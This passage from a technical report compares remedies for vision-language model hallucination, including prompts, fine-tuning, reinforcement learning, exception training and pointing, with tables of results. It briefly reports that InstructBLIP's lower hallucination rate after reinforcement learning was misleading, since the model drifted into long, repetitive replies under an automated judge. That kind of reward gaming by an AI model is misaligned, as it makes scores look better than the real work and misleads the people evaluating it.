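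The prompt told the model to "check if the image contains mentioned information" before answering. The researchers used 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an answer received a reward of +1 if Llama-3.3-70B judged that it meant the same as the reference answer, and −1 if not. Llama-3.3-70B also judged the final test, so the table uses the verdicts of a second judge, a model from the GPT-4o series. The table shows hallucination rates in percent, where lower is better.

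| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Average | 61.9 | 60.3 | 46.0 | 31.1 |

The prompt lowered the average rate by 1.6 points, supervised fine-tuning by 15.9 and reinforcement learning by 30.8. The prompt's effect varied widely between models. It lowered the rate considerably for LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen model, but raised it by 19 points for the smaller Qwen model. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only with the prompt, stayed at 57 percent.

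Every test question contains a false assumption, so a model that learned to deny everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the trained models on nine general tests. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely fell on most of them, and LLaVA-1.5's scores were also stable, so these two models had not simply learned to deny everything. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on one test after supervised fine-tuning and about three quarters of its score on two others after reinforcement learning.

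InstructBLIP's lower hallucination rate after reinforcement learning is also misleading. During training, the model began to write long, repetitive replies, and the judge's average rating of its answers fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. For the Qwen models, hallucination rates varied more across three runs with reinforcement learning (standard deviations of 4 to 5 points) than with supervised fine-tuning (less than 1 point). The researchers kept the training set for reinforcement learning small because longer training made models collapse.

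Training also helped less with complicated conflicts. After reinforcement learning, LLaVA-NeXT still hallucinated on 22 percent of questions about absent objects, 40 percent of those with a wrong attribute and 56 percent of those with a wrong relationship.

A false assumption in a question may be easier to train against than prior knowledge, because the model can compare specific words in the question with the picture. The question about the puma contains no false assumption to check.

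### Training with accurate and misleading text

A model trained to distrust one source of information may also ignore that source when it is right. Deng and colleagues, who studied written descriptions that contradict a photograph, designed their training data to avoid this. They used only 1,000 examples, split equally among text without images, questions about photographs with no description, and questions about photographs with an accurate, a false or an irrelevant description. The table shows the percentage of photograph questions answered correctly.

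| Model and remedy | No description | Accurate | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, none | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, instruction | 79.5 | 92.3 | 34.3 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuning | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction | 85.5 | 92.6 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuning | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

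Fine-tuning recovered 84 percent of the accuracy that LLaVA-NeXT had lost to false descriptions and 92 percent of what Qwen2-VL had lost, compared with about 11 percent for the instruction. But both models lost 1 to 2 points on questions without a description and about 5 points on questions with an accurate one, so fine-tuning would be a poor choice for a user whose descriptions are nearly always right. When the researchers left the text-only examples out of the training data, the models tended to reject descriptions whether or not they were accurate.

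The training photographs all came from one collection of everyday scenes, and the benefit carried over unevenly to other kinds of image. On a test of identifying a web page's brand, where the page's code can contain a false brand name, LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy over the three kinds of text rose from 46.4 to 72.3 percent. It rose from 51.1 to 56.2 percent on scanned documents, but only from 41.0 to 41.6 percent on mathematical problems with pictures. Qwen2-VL gained 6.9, 8.1 and 3.3 points on the same three tests. Training on everyday scenes may therefore do little for a very different task.

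### Training on exceptions

Ma and colleagues used text-only training to weaken a model's prior knowledge. In their method, MAPS, they first give the model multiple-choice questions about common beliefs, such as that water flows downwards. They select the beliefs for which the model gives one option a probability above 90 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 sentences about real exceptions to each, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. The researchers train the model on these sentences so that it no longer treats the usual answer as the only possible one.

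The researchers compared MAPS with two methods that act on the model's answers. NaPO uses *preference training* to raise the probability of an answer based on the picture relative to one based on the prior. The other method, which they call Post-hoc, comes from *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2025). It estimates the prior by giving the model an empty image, then penalises answers the prior makes likely. This resembles a decoding penalty, but Ma and colleagues class it as a training method.

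The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns are percentages on ViSiP-Bench. The last two give percentage-point changes on four general tests of visual reasoning and understanding.

| Method | Correct | Prior answer kept | Average change, general tests | Worst change on one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 42.7 | – | – |
| NaPO | 57.3 | 37.1 | −4.9 | −6.4 |
| MAPS | 59.0 | 35.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
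| Post-hoc | 61.9 | 32.1 | −13.5 | −18.4 |

With all three methods, when the model gave up a prior answer, it mostly switched to the correct one. Post-hoc helped most on the rare scenes but badly damaged the model's general ability. It also increased how often the model picked the rare option without seeing the picture, from 147 to 385 of the 4,500 questions. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a collapse towards random answers, although random guessing would give about 1,125.

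MAPS raised accuracy by 7.7 points, more than four times the gain from the instruction to focus on the image, with almost no loss on the general tests. It also raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.2 points in six other open models, whose general scores changed by at most 0.9 points. The training contained no pictures, so it is unlikely to have improved what the encoder extracts. The gain suggests that some of the errors on these scenes came from the models' prior knowledge, and that weakening this prior lets a model use information it already has.

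It is uncertain how well MAPS transfers to other beliefs. The exceptions used in training seem to concern the same list of 1,200 beliefs as the test, though the researchers kept the specific content of the two separate. A hospital or factory would need its own list, and someone would have to know in advance which beliefs are likely to mislead the model.

The 90 percent threshold is also a compromise. Lowering it to 50 percent, with the same amount of training text, brought in beliefs the model held less firmly. Accuracy on ViSiP-Bench rose from 59.0 to 60.9 percent, but accuracy on one of the general tests, which covers many academic subjects, fell from 56.8 to 50.9 percent.

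Switching to a different model can help more than any of these remedies. Without special training, InternVL3.5 scored 44.6 percent on ViSiP-Bench with 8 billion parameters and 63.0 percent with 38 billion. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9 percent. Ma and colleagues write that scale does not solve the problem, and even GPT-5.5 kept its prior answer 26 percent of the time. But in nearly every comparison between models of the same family, the larger model kept its prior answer less often.

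### Models trained to point

The remedies described so far change how strongly a model relies on its prior. Training a model to point at objects also gives it a better way to count. The model writes the coordinates of each object before giving the total, so each object it counts is tied to a location in the image.

In Vo and colleagues' tests on VLMBias, models with this training averaged 36.02 percent accuracy, about twice the 17.05 percent of the five main models, even though those were much larger commercial systems. The advantage was greatest on animal legs, which the two Molmo models counted correctly 82.78 and 90.11 percent of the time when they pointed, while the main models averaged 2.12 percent. The extra legs must therefore be visible enough for a VLM to count.

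Those two figures cover only the questions on which the models pointed, which might have been easier than the rest. Changing "how many" to "count" allows a partial check. It raised the share of questions on which the Molmo models pointed by 24 percentage points and their accuracy by 15.8 points. If the wording affected accuracy only by making the models point, pointing raised accuracy on those extra questions by about 66 points (15.8 / 0.24). A similar estimate for o4-mini's image tools gives about 6 points.

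Pointing brought little or no gain in some other VLMBias domains. It suits separate objects such as legs better than the rows of a game board, and the optical illusions mostly require a comparison, not a count. A model also has to learn to point by training on many pictures in which someone has marked where the objects are. A prompt can trigger pointing in a model that has learned it, but telling ordinary models to locate each leg first barely helped.

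Learning to point does not protect a model from other misleading information either. Deng and colleagues found that false descriptions lowered Molmo-7B-D's accuracy on photograph questions from 76.3 to 49.3 percent. When a web page's code contained a false brand name, the model's accuracy at recognising the brand fell from 87.4 to 41.4 percent, the largest drop among the ten models they tested.
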